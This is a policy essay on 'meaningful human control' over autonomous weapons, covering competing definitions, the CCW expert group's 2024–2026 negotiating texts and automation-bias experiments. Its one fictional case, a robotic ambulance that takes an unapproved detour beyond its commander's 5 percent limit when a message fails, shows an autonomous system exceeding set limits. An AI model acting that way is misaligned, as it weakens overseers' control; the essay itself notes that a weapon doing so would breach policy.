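One image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting the snow behind the wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that has hit only tanks might be detecting hot engines rather than tanks, if it has flown only where every hot engine belonged to a tank.

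Engineers can improve tracking by making the system more perceptive or its surroundings simpler. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists might still be under meaningful control on a road closed to them. The same reasoning would favour using a radar-hunting weapon over open sea instead of near a town. But tracking does not settle whose reasons count or how reliable the system must be. It also does not guarantee decent behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it is doing what the commander wants, with the benefit that the commander is clearly to blame.

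### At launch or until impact

A commander may fully understand a weapon and its target area at launch, but the situation can change while the weapon is still searching. Some critics of autonomous weapons therefore want an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. That requirement would rule out many of the ways weapons are already used.

In *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), Cook, a United States Air Force lawyer, treats the delay as a matter of degree and proposes that the officials who review new weapons weigh three factors together.

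- Time: how long could pass between the moment when people lose the ability to abort or divert the weapon and its last possible strike?
- Geography: how large is the area in which it could strike, and what is in that area? Open sea or empty desert counts in a weapon's favour, and a few crowded city blocks count against it.
- Discernment: how well can the weapon tell targets from other things, and must it do so before attacking?

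A weapon that does badly on one or two of the three factors must do very well on the rest. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, does well on all three because it flies for only a few minutes, stays within about 100 kilometres of its launch point and pursues a designated aircraft. An anti-personnel landmine can wait for decades and cannot tell a soldier from a child or an animal. Cook would expect it to fail this test unless soldiers laid it where no civilians could go and removed it afterwards. An uncrewed vessel planned by the Pentagon's research agency falls in between. It could hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact, but its designers could improve its standing by making it check in regularly, shrinking its patrol area or narrowing its list of targets.

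This makes the test useful to engineers, who can see which changes would help. But Cook doesn't say how to score the factors or what score would pass. Because the factors can offset each other, a government confident in its recognition software could claim that good discernment makes up for a long search in a populated area. Discernment is also harder for outsiders to check than area or flight time, which anyone can measure. Cook concedes that states would probably exploit the ambiguity.

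### The operator or the institution

Many people make significant decisions in a military attack, so it isn't obvious whose control matters. When a squad storms a building, a senior officer has written the rules for using force, a local commander has approved the mission, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot.

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher, argued in 2018 that autonomous weapons should be considered within the whole military targeting process, in which the people who plan, check, approve and carry out an attack share control. The Dutch government took a similar "wider loop" view. This describes a strike on a planned target better than a model of one operator pressing a button, because the pilot may know less about the target than anyone else involved.

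The argument that planning provides human control is less convincing when the weapon has to find its own targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 report for ICRAC, accept that planners can exercise control over targets whose existence and location they know in advance. But planners cannot examine a target that nobody has found yet or know who will be near it, and what they do know becomes less useful the longer the weapon loiters. Even an institution that plans carefully may have no control over the facts that determine whether a particular strike is lawful.

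Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can control an attack from far away and well in advance. But they deny that following the official procedure is enough for control, because a procedure can require judgments that a commander is not able to make. Before using an autonomous weapon, a commander would have to judge how well it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could hack it, whether staff could switch it off in time, and how well trained its operators are.

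Their second condition, tracing, is meant to deal with this. There must be at least one person involved in designing or using the system who:

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Meaningful human control requires the same person to understand the weapon and accept moral responsibility for its use. Suppose that the programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the software because they have had too little training. Everyone may have followed the rules, but the weapon is not under meaningful human control because nobody has both the knowledge and the responsibility.

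Tracing therefore lets an institution divide up the work but not separate these two things. The phrase "in a position to understand" is a weak point, because a commander who received the manual and never read it might qualify. The paper's discussion of training suggests that the phrase is meant to require real understanding, but an army could satisfy the literal wording with much less.

### Four systems under five definitions

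Amoroso and Tamburrini think that the search for a single formula is itself the mistake. In their view, human control has to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, keep someone accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. How much control this takes depends on the weapon and how an army uses it. They adapted a scale with five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
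2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within a mission that people defined earlier, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default, but states could agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules about what a weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A person would only need to approve the program's choice if planners have already chosen the targets, or if the weapon operates in a place such as a desert or the high seas and someone confirms that no civilians are there. Human supervision would be enough only for purely defensive weapons such as the Phalanx. If a weapon loiters, learns or swarms, that should count in favour of a stricter level. Level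 5 is unacceptable unless the limits on area and time are so tight that people have in effect made the targeting decisions themselves.

The Brimstone, a British missile, illustrates the difference between levels 1 and 5. If a crew fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks, the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves, but people have chosen the targets. If the crew fires a missile into a "kill box" and leaves it to find a target, Amoroso and Tamburrini see a missing link between the human decision and the strike. The original Brimstone could only work autonomously, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that a person could aim with a laser.

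The table applies five of these definitions to the Phalanx, the Harpy, the link-loss drone and Habsora. Amoroso and Tamburrini explicitly approve of the Phalanx, and Horowitz and Scharre explicitly accept supervised defences like it. Most of the other verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording.

| System | ICRAC (2014) | Horowitz and Scharre | Tracking and tracing | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Cook |
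|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx defending a ship | Fails; no time to consider each target | Passes | Passes if the crew understands what the gun could mistake for a missile and few such things are nearby | Passes as a supervised defence | Probably passes; short range and a narrow target profile |
| Harpy searching an area for radars | Fails; nobody considers each target | Passes if the commander knows enough about the area | Doubtful; it responds to radar signals but not to people nearby | Fails; it loiters and nobody approves the target | Uncertain; it can search for two and a half hours, but for a distinctive kind of target |
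| Link-loss drone | Fails once nobody can call it off | Passes | Mostly passes, but cannot respond to a late change | Passes; a person selected the target | Passes; a brief flight to a chosen target |
| Habsora | Depends on how long officers deliberate | Depends on what officers know about each target | Depends on whether officers understand its errors | Passes if officers choose among suggestions; needs an exception if they only approve | Barely applies; the software does not control a weapon |

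The Harpy is the hardest case. Horowitz and Scharre could accept it because a well-informed commander decided to use it, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject it because nobody chose the particular radar it attacks. More facts about the Harpy would not settle this, because they disagree about whether a human must choose each individual target.

Habsora exposes a different weakness. Cook's factors measure what a weapon may do after people lose control of it, so they help little when a person makes the final decision badly. A rating on the five-level scale depends heavily on whether officers choose among suggestions or merely approve them, and an officer working down a list could plausibly describe the job either way. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to address this by also requiring the software to give its reasons in terms operators can understand. No definition can settle how carefully officers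 actually examine such suggestions, because that is a question about their behaviour.

### Rigid and open standards

A treaty that required a person to deliberate over every target would forbid long-accepted missile defences such as the Phalanx. Relaxing the rule to allow any weapon that a person supervises would permit the Phalanx, but it might also permit a drone that hunts for vehicles in a town. A single threshold for all weapons is therefore likely to be too strict for missile defence or too lenient for attacks among civilians.

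A standard that varies with context avoids this problem, but somebody has to judge the context, usually the government that wants to use the weapon. When Britain adopted "context-appropriate human involvement" in 2022, campaigners welcomed the admission that some weapons would be unacceptable but complained, in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, that the policy lacked detail. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the GGE now also uses a context-based term, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", instead of "meaningful human control". Such an open standard can easily accommodate the Phalanx, but it may not forbid anything.

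Defenders of open standards answer that law is full of them. Courts decide whether a driver took "reasonable" care, and military lawyers decide whether expected civilian harm would be "excessive". Cook argues that lawyers and judges are used to weighing several factors and could do the same with autonomous weapons. This is a fair reply to the objection that a vague rule cannot be law. But "reasonable" care has become fairly clear because courts have applied it in a huge number of cases and published their decisions, whereas targeting decisions rarely reach a court. Article 36 complained in 2013 that Britain did not publish its legal reviews of new weapons and kept its rules of engagement confidential. Under such secrecy, defence ministries could each interpret "meaningful" differently for a long time.

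A vague term can also attract support that a precise one would lose. Crootof points out that states often agree on a broad principle, such as the right to life, and work out later what it requires. Existing law forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause unnecessary suffering. Both rules clearly exclude some extreme weapons but leave room for honest disagreement about others. But that disagreement may never end. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate, the United States replied that mines which deactivate themselves were not. The general principle did not resolve the dispute, and many states eventually negotiated a specific ban.

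Crootof would also add a floor, under which no interpretation of "meaningful human control" may weaken the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. This floor does not set a minimum amount of human control. Suppose that a commander can attack a target with a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. Under a very strict reading of the standard, the bomber might be preferable because a person stays closer to the attack, even if the munition would endanger fewer civilians. Crootof would reject that reading. The floor therefore stops the standard from becoming so strict that it leads to more deaths, but it adds nothing to the protection that existing law provides against a standard that is too lax.

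Other proposals do set a minimum level of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini would rule out level 5 in almost all cases, and the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people. Combining a few firm prohibitions with an open standard for everything else seems the best way to resolve the dilemma. The Phalanx could remain legal while the most dangerous uses were forbidden, and there would be no need for a single threshold that suits both.

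The prohibitions would still need categories, which governments would dispute. An exception for defensive weapons seems safe when they are shooting down missiles, but Cook asks what happens if a weapon fires at the launcher inside enemy territory, or does so before the launcher has fired. A state might even call a weapon defensive because it attacks "invaders" across the whole South China Sea. Negotiators could reduce this problem by replacing the word "defensive" with a physical description, such as weapons that intercept incoming munitions near the site they protect.

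### From concept to engineering

Engineers cannot build "meaningful" control into a weapon without more specific requirements, so recent work has tried to break the concept into properties they can design and test. Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier reviews to identify four elements that most definitions share. Operators need training and clear information. They need a way to intervene, with enough time to understand what is happening. The system must be predictable and reliable in extensive tests, and someone must be accountable for it from design to retirement. Engineers can test much of this directly, for example by measuring how long operators take to understand a warning.

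*"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on how armies might command soldiers and machines together, discusses a similar list by Boutin and Woodcock. The list includes understanding how the system behaves in its environment, monitoring its reliability, defining its targets and restrictions, and leaving people room for legal judgment. The paper concludes that standard army procedures already give commanders acceptable, though not absolute, control over how their forces perform. This may be true of human units, which the procedures were developed for, but it is much less certain that the same procedures would reveal a flaw in a target profile.

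*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (October 2026) proposes measuring control as a single number. It concerns software used to attack computer systems, but the method could apply to physical weapons too. The score combines a state's ability to understand the system (weighted 0.25), predict it (0.25), override it (0.30), intervene in time (0.10) and audit its decisions afterwards (0.10). The paper calls the weights illustrative and reports finding no published study that had asked people how much each dimension should count.

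The choice of weights matters. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1 and the score is a weighted sum, a system that is perfect except that its operators have no time to intervene would still score 0.90, even though they could never use its stop button. Requiring a minimum score on each dimension would prevent this, but it would also bring back the problem of the fixed threshold, because a minimum intervention time suitable for a drone over a town could rule out missile defence.

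*Human-controllable AI* (2025), which extends the concept to AI in general, instead treats control as meaningful only if it allows responsibility to rest with a person. This standard is close to tracing and probably nearer to what the campaigners meant in 2013, but it is much harder to measure.

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "meaningful human command". They argue that close control wastes the speed of autonomous systems and fails when an enemy jams the communications link. Armies already let junior officers act on their own initiative within a commander's stated intent, and machines could work the same way. Responsibility would rest on the whole unit's rules and training rather than on one person's ability to intervene.

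In one fictional example, a robotic vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to ask before taking any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message that does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision partway through.

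It is sensible for an ambulance to carry on when nobody answers, since waiting might kill the patient. A weapon that did the same would breach the American directive. It could extend its search area because nobody answered, and a commander's approval afterwards would not help anyone it had already hit.

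## What happened when governments negotiated a common text?

The CCW decides by consensus, so governments with very different ideas of human control had to agree on one text. The GGE met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to write it. Its mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, gathered possible points of agreement in a "rolling text" and revised it during the talks. The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026, and in November a Review Conference of the CCW's 128 member states decided what to do next.

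Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts of the final week, including the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). They are not official records, so quotations from the speakers may be slightly inexact.

### From the December draft to the September report

The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combined prohibitions with softer measures. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" and listed five measures by which states "should" provide it:

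- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- no significant change to the mission without human intervention, even through machine learning during the operation;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

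The list resembles the limits the ICRC wants for attacks on military equipment, but the draft had no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. An earlier version had also restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", and on 1 September the ICRC asked the group to restore that restriction.

The table shows what happened to the main safeguards from December to September. Its last column is based on accounts of the adopted report by In den Bosch, Türkiye and Sari. "Unclear" means that none of them described what happened to the clause.

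| Safeguard | December 2025 draft | Final week of talks | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability and traceability | Neither term; testing, training and understandable interfaces instead | One delegation welcomed wording that introduced both | Unclear; the chair described a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and effects |
| Ban on use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Included | The draft still had prohibitions | Unclear; the chair mentioned prohibitions without listing them |
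| Cap on the number of engagements | Included | Dropped from the chair's proposal of 1 September; five states and the ICRC wanted it back | Unclear |
| Human approval of changes to the mission | Included | Included, over objections from the United States, Israel and China | Apparently kept, with a reservation by Türkiye |
| Timely deactivation | Included, with self-destruction as an alternative | Included; the United States and China wanted weaker wording | Unclear |
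| Defined perimeter and military objects only | Included | No longer a separate measure; limits on area and target type remained | Unclear |
| The phrase describing the human role | "Human judgment and control" | The chair reversed the order | "Control and human judgment" |

Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct afterwards what a weapon did and why. The December draft required states to have ways to investigate incidents, which is hard to do without a record of the weapon's actions. The chair introduced the December changes to observers at an online consultation on 28 January 2026, and Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, described the mood as cautiously optimistic, with some remaining concerns. During the final session, according to a United Nations transcript, one delegation welcomed the introduction of "predictability, explainability and traceability". In den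 Bosch mentioned none of these terms when he presented the adopted report a week later.

The ban on unpredictable effects applied only to effects that users could not anticipate and limit "as required by IHL", so a government that thinks IHL requires little foresight would give up little by accepting it. Still, under the ban, commanders would have had to be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects to that standard before using it. The requirement that In den Bosch described, that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, is weaker on its own, because a commander may understand that a munition will attack anything with a hot engine and still be unable to limit what it hits.

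The cap on engagements was the most concrete safeguard at risk. If a commander releases a weapon over a few square kilometres for an hour, and its target profile turns out to match farm tractors, limits on area and time would let it attack every tractor there, but a cap of two engagements would stop it after the second. Norway called the cap "a very practical way" to keep a weapon's actions in line with its commander's intent, because the weapon would need new authorisation to continue. Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted the cap back, and the ICRC named Portugal, Ireland and Egypt as allies. Denmark welcomed its deletion. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but a commander is more likely to set a limit that the text names.

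States disagreed over whether the clause on changes to the mission was too weak or too strict. The draft shown on screen on 1 September allowed substantial changes only if a human carried them out or authorised them. Belgium wanted the text to specify a human operating the system, because otherwise a weapon could propose a change and an employee of the manufacturer with no part in the operation could approve it. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL, a prohibition that would have added nothing to existing law. The United States also found the clause problematic, and China feared that it might require constant human control.

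Türkiye recorded a reservation about paragraph 36D on the last day, which suggests that some version of this clause survived there. Türkiye understands the paragraph to still allow a weapon to act autonomously, including to navigate and protect itself, within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier. On that reading, the clause restricts less when the parameters are broader.

Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were obligatory. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC considered all the measures necessary and pointed out that they were already undemanding because they set no maximum area or time. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances, and Israel wanted to add "where appropriate".

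The chair's introductory sentence to the list left open whether the measures were mandatory or optional. Norway called it "quite clever" for that reason, and Pakistan would accept it if mandatory language could not be agreed. Such ambiguity helps a text get adopted, but it would leave an officer unsure whether a weapon must have a time limit.

The United States wanted some of the text to be stronger. It considered "can limit" too weak because the law requires people to actually limit harm to civilians where necessary. It regarded three measures as always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. But it wanted to require deactivation and intervention during an attack only "to the extent feasible". Its list therefore protected human decisions before an attack more strongly than people's ability to stop one.

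### Does the order of the words matter?

Belgium reminded the group that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise, because Belgium and many others had started from "meaningful human control". In 2025 the United States had opposed combining judgment and control "in a single package", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It argued that a single standard leaves more room for different interpretations than a detailed account of existing duties. Austria replied that the term did not go far beyond existing law. In March 2026 the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*), but many delegations rejected this as too weak.

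On 1 September the chair proposed "control and human judgment". The word "human" can describe both nouns in the old phrase but only "judgment" in the new one, so the text no longer plainly requires human control. Four governments interpreted the change as follows.

- Israel welcomed it. Paired in the old order, the two words "strongly" invited readers to infer a duty of ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Israel thinks people can also exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon.
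- The United Kingdom also supported the change, because it thinks human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that armed forces use. Others apply to the weapon itself or to the way an institution governs it, and human judgment puts the law into effect through all of them.
- Portugal argued that control must be inherently human, according to the British delegate, who understood the concern but disagreed.
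- Pakistan wanted the old order. People set the area, the duration and the target profile, and "there is no other actor who would do these things". Leaving "human" off "control" could suggest that a machine might control itself. Pakistan also thought judgment should come first because people must work out what the law requires before they can apply it to a weapon.

Britain and Pakistan were describing much the same practice. If a weapon's software calls off an attack when it recognises an ambulance, Britain could count the software as a measure of control, while Pakistan would look for control in the decision to rely on that software and the limits around it. The difference matters if the software fails, because in Pakistan's view someone should have been able to limit the damage.

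Pakistan's worry was plausible. Later the same afternoon, Finland argued that a weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack even after people had lost the ability to. This could be a useful safety feature, but it would hardly count as human control.

China, Pakistan and Sri Lanka wanted to return to the old order, while Japan supported the new one, so the dispute did not simply divide military powers from everyone else. Several governments accepted the change only on certain conditions. Norway would accept it if the rest of the text preserved the substance of human control, and Belgium wanted mandatory measures in return. The chair's new order prevailed, but Belgium may not have got the measures it wanted, since Austria later complained about "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute.

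The draft's next sentence may have mattered more than the word order. It let people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that using the weapon would comply with IHL. Israel objected that this might require a human determination for every use. Pakistan feared that it required too little, because a state could satisfy the paragraph by concluding in good faith before launch that an attack would be lawful, even if it had little or no power to restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway added that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

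### Control "throughout the operation"

Ireland proposed requiring people to make the necessary judgment and "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". It made clear that this did not mean constant direct human control.

Singapore still thought the text required human control throughout a system's operation. Its delegate said such a duty would contradict "the very notion of autonomy", and gave the example of an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, when a person probably could not intervene meaningfully. Finland shared the concern and wanted to delete the words "throughout the operation of the system". It noted that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack.

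Norway replied to Singapore that it read the phrase to mean that if the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply the outcome to the weapon at that time. This reading works well for air defence, because a ship's crew can judge beforehand that anything approaching at missile speed from a certain direction is a threat, and no new legal question normally arises in the last few seconds.

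The ICRC, speaking shortly after Singapore, agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said it does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. That means being able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC said this requirement follows from existing law and found it in both the Irish proposal and the chair's draft. A missile defence gun can meet this standard without anyone approving each shot, if its crew has kept friendly and civilian aircraft out of its way.

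The harder case is a munition that searches for two hours while refugees move into the area. Norway's reading would require somebody to be able to respond. The United States was willing to include measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, but again only "to the extent feasible". If an enemy jammed the radio link, intervention would no longer be feasible, and the American wording would excuse its absence. A commander who expected jamming could still limit the weapon's flight to a few minutes, but only a text with firm limits would require that.

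On 4 September, hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate put on record its interpretation that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye also understood that the phrase should not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Norway and Ireland had already conceded that constant control was not required, but not that a judgment made before launch is always enough. Türkiye's statement did not resolve that disagreement.

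### The definition in paragraph 25

The group made more progress on which weapons the text should cover. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results without a human operator intervening. Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the definition "a mixed success".

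The most important word is "capable". In den Bosch recorded the understanding that a weapon's classification depends on what it can do, not on its purpose or primary function. The group considered but did not adopt proposals based on purpose and function. Classifying weapons by capability closes a gap in the American directive, under which a drone with an autonomous mode might avoid senior review if nobody planned to use that mode. That drone would count as autonomous under paragraph 25 whatever its owners intended. A gun that defends a ship against missiles would seem to count too if it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft.

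Paragraph 25 also follows the June draft in treating a weapon as autonomous if it has only a set of potential targets, but not if people have chosen the group of targets. It narrows the chosen group to a "specific group of targets".

In den Bosch's explanation makes it harder to stretch the word "group" to cover all of an enemy's radars. A specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. Within a category or class of target, the weapon selects which objects to attack. A battery of four radars that scouts have located would therefore be a specific group, but "any hostile radar in this area" would not.

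This explanation comes close to the American definition, which also excludes general classes of target. But it is in the chair's statement to the meeting, so a government that reads only the paragraph could miss it or ignore it. In den Bosch also didn't set a time after which a group stops being specific, which leaves the same loophole as in the American definition when a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive.

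Sari's main criticism concerns networks. Earlier drafts, including the one from June, required components to be "functionally integrated", so equipment counted as a component only if the weapon needed it to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch thought the newer wording, "operating together", meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it.

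In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it, and a computer elsewhere may assign a weapon to it. These roles can change from one attack to the next. The definition depends on capability, so a sensor might become part of an autonomous weapon system merely because it could contribute to an attack. States party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, might then have to review the legality of equipment that people don't usually think of as a weapon. Sari doesn't think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but it is unclear whether the group intended it.

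### The Review Conference

The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting held a week after the report's adoption, where governments praised the report for different reasons. Austria wanted to use it as the basis for negotiating a protocol, a binding addition to the CCW. Russia hoped that the conference would endorse it, but wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United Kingdom stressed preserving the consensus, and China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

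Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Varella reported that more than 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text when the March session began, and more than 70 when it ended. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW members among the states ready to negotiate, just over half of the CCW's membership. During the conference, the coalition published a larger figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes these 98 states more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, so the increase may partly reflect a broader definition of support.

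Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They wanted states to negotiate one within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Both countries already opposed new binding instruments in March, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

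The conference ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. It gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, explained to AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", as reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). States will not decide whether the instrument should be binding until the GGE has finished drafting it.

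Under the consensus rule, one determined objector was enough to block the treaty mandate. News reports differ on who was responsible for its collapse. Bot Mutiny, following the *Guardian*, attributes it to Russian objections, while Jurist blames opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia.

### How consensus shapes the text

A government content with existing law loses little if talks fail, so it can hold out longer than one that badly wants a treaty. This probably explains why so many of the late changes weakened the text. Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree", in which delegations delete whatever anyone dislikes. By 1 September, Switzerland thought the group had reduced the practical measures considerably, "perhaps already too much". After the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last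 minute.

The group also worked on the understanding, noted in the December draft, that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. This lets a government accept a clause it dislikes in return for one it wants, but it also allows any government to reopen any clause on the final evening, when the others have the most to lose. The group suspended its formal meeting on 4 September with the report unfinished, "stopped the clock" so that its mandate would not expire, and reconvened at half past seven to finish.

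Sometimes vague wording does little harm. Israel wanted one paragraph to refer only to IHL, while Pakistan and Ukraine wanted a wider reference to international law. The United States suggested international law "applicable in armed conflict", which Norway thought meant much the same as the wider reference. In den Bosch later used this wording to summarise the adopted text. The wording leaves open how far human rights law applies in war, but governments were never going to settle that in a document about autonomous weapons.

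Vagueness about control is more damaging, because the group had met to discuss control. Consensus did at least bring the governments most likely to build these weapons into the agreement. A treaty negotiated only by willing states could be stricter. States have negotiated this way before, on anti-personnel mines, but Russia has said that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive.

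### Progress or agreement on words?

In den Bosch called the adopted elements "a monumental result", and the Swiss government called the November mandate a "significant step forward". Some campaigners also saw value in the text. Bonnie Docherty welcomed the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations in a statement delivered on 1 September, published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). After the adoption, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the talks' progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

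The definition is the best evidence for this view. A few years earlier, France, Germany and China had proposed banning classes of weapon so extreme that hardly any army would want them. Paragraph 25 instead describes weapons that armies already own, and Russia and the United States did not block it. Future negotiators can start from this description, although the report lets states revise it.

The case that governments agreed only on wording is much stronger for the paragraphs on control. When Türkiye joined the consensus, it recorded its understanding that the elements created no legal obligations and that "must" only reflected duties each state already had. Austria wanted to use the group's work as a basis for a binding instrument, which Türkiye opposed. Australia had insisted during the week that control and human judgment were a means of complying with IHL, not a separate duty.

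Israel and Norway could both cite the agreed phrase, "control and human judgment", to support opposing views of the munition that searches for two hours and cannot be recalled. Israel could argue that the planners exercised judgment and indirect control when they chose the area and the target profile. Norway could argue that the planners lacked control once refugees arrived, because nobody could act on a fresh assessment. The ICRC had asked in March for a text that went beyond restating IHL by clarifying how the law applies to autonomous weapons and adding specific measures, but the agreed phrase does neither for this munition.

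The campaigners were therefore disappointed in November by the content of the new mandate as well as the pace. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Thöni expects the GGE to spend the next two years working out which weapons states can forbid and which they can only regulate. It will have to do this under the same consensus rule, with the same governments able to object.

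## Does a person who approves each target really decide?

A weapon that cannot attack until a person approves the target is not an autonomous weapon under the definition governments adopted in September 2026. Human approval is also the strictest form of partial control in most compromise policies. But a person can approve a target with a single click, and the policies specify little about what that person must know or do first.

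An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a commander who receives a strike recommendation at 2.47 am. An ally's AI model produced it with a confidence score of 0.94, and intelligence staff the commander has never met spent sixteen hours building the case. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The strike goes well, but the commander has had to improvise a way to check it.

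For approval to be a real decision, that commander would need four things:

- independent information, meaning some evidence about the target that does not come from the software (the confidence score doesn't count, because the same model produced it);
- enough time to examine that evidence;
- the competence to interpret it and to know what kinds of mistake the software makes;
- the authority to refuse, without a penalty for slowing things down.

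Discussions of human approval focus mostly on how much time the reviewer has, because time is easy to measure. Independent information probably matters more, since a reviewer who spends an hour rereading the software's summary still cannot see what it left out. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, adds that software may determine which options reach the commander. A commander who sees one highlighted building can reject it but cannot compare it with alternatives that never appeared on the screen.

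### Experiments with machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. This can kill people too, as it did when the crew of the Vincennes disregarded correct data about an airliner.

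For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most trials they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They did so 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, a statistical model estimated the rate at 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. This fits the theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the rates include changes made after correct advice, so they show how easily each group was swayed without showing how often it was misled.

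Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked at wrong advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier sample. The comparison used the easier images, which participants could check against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong.

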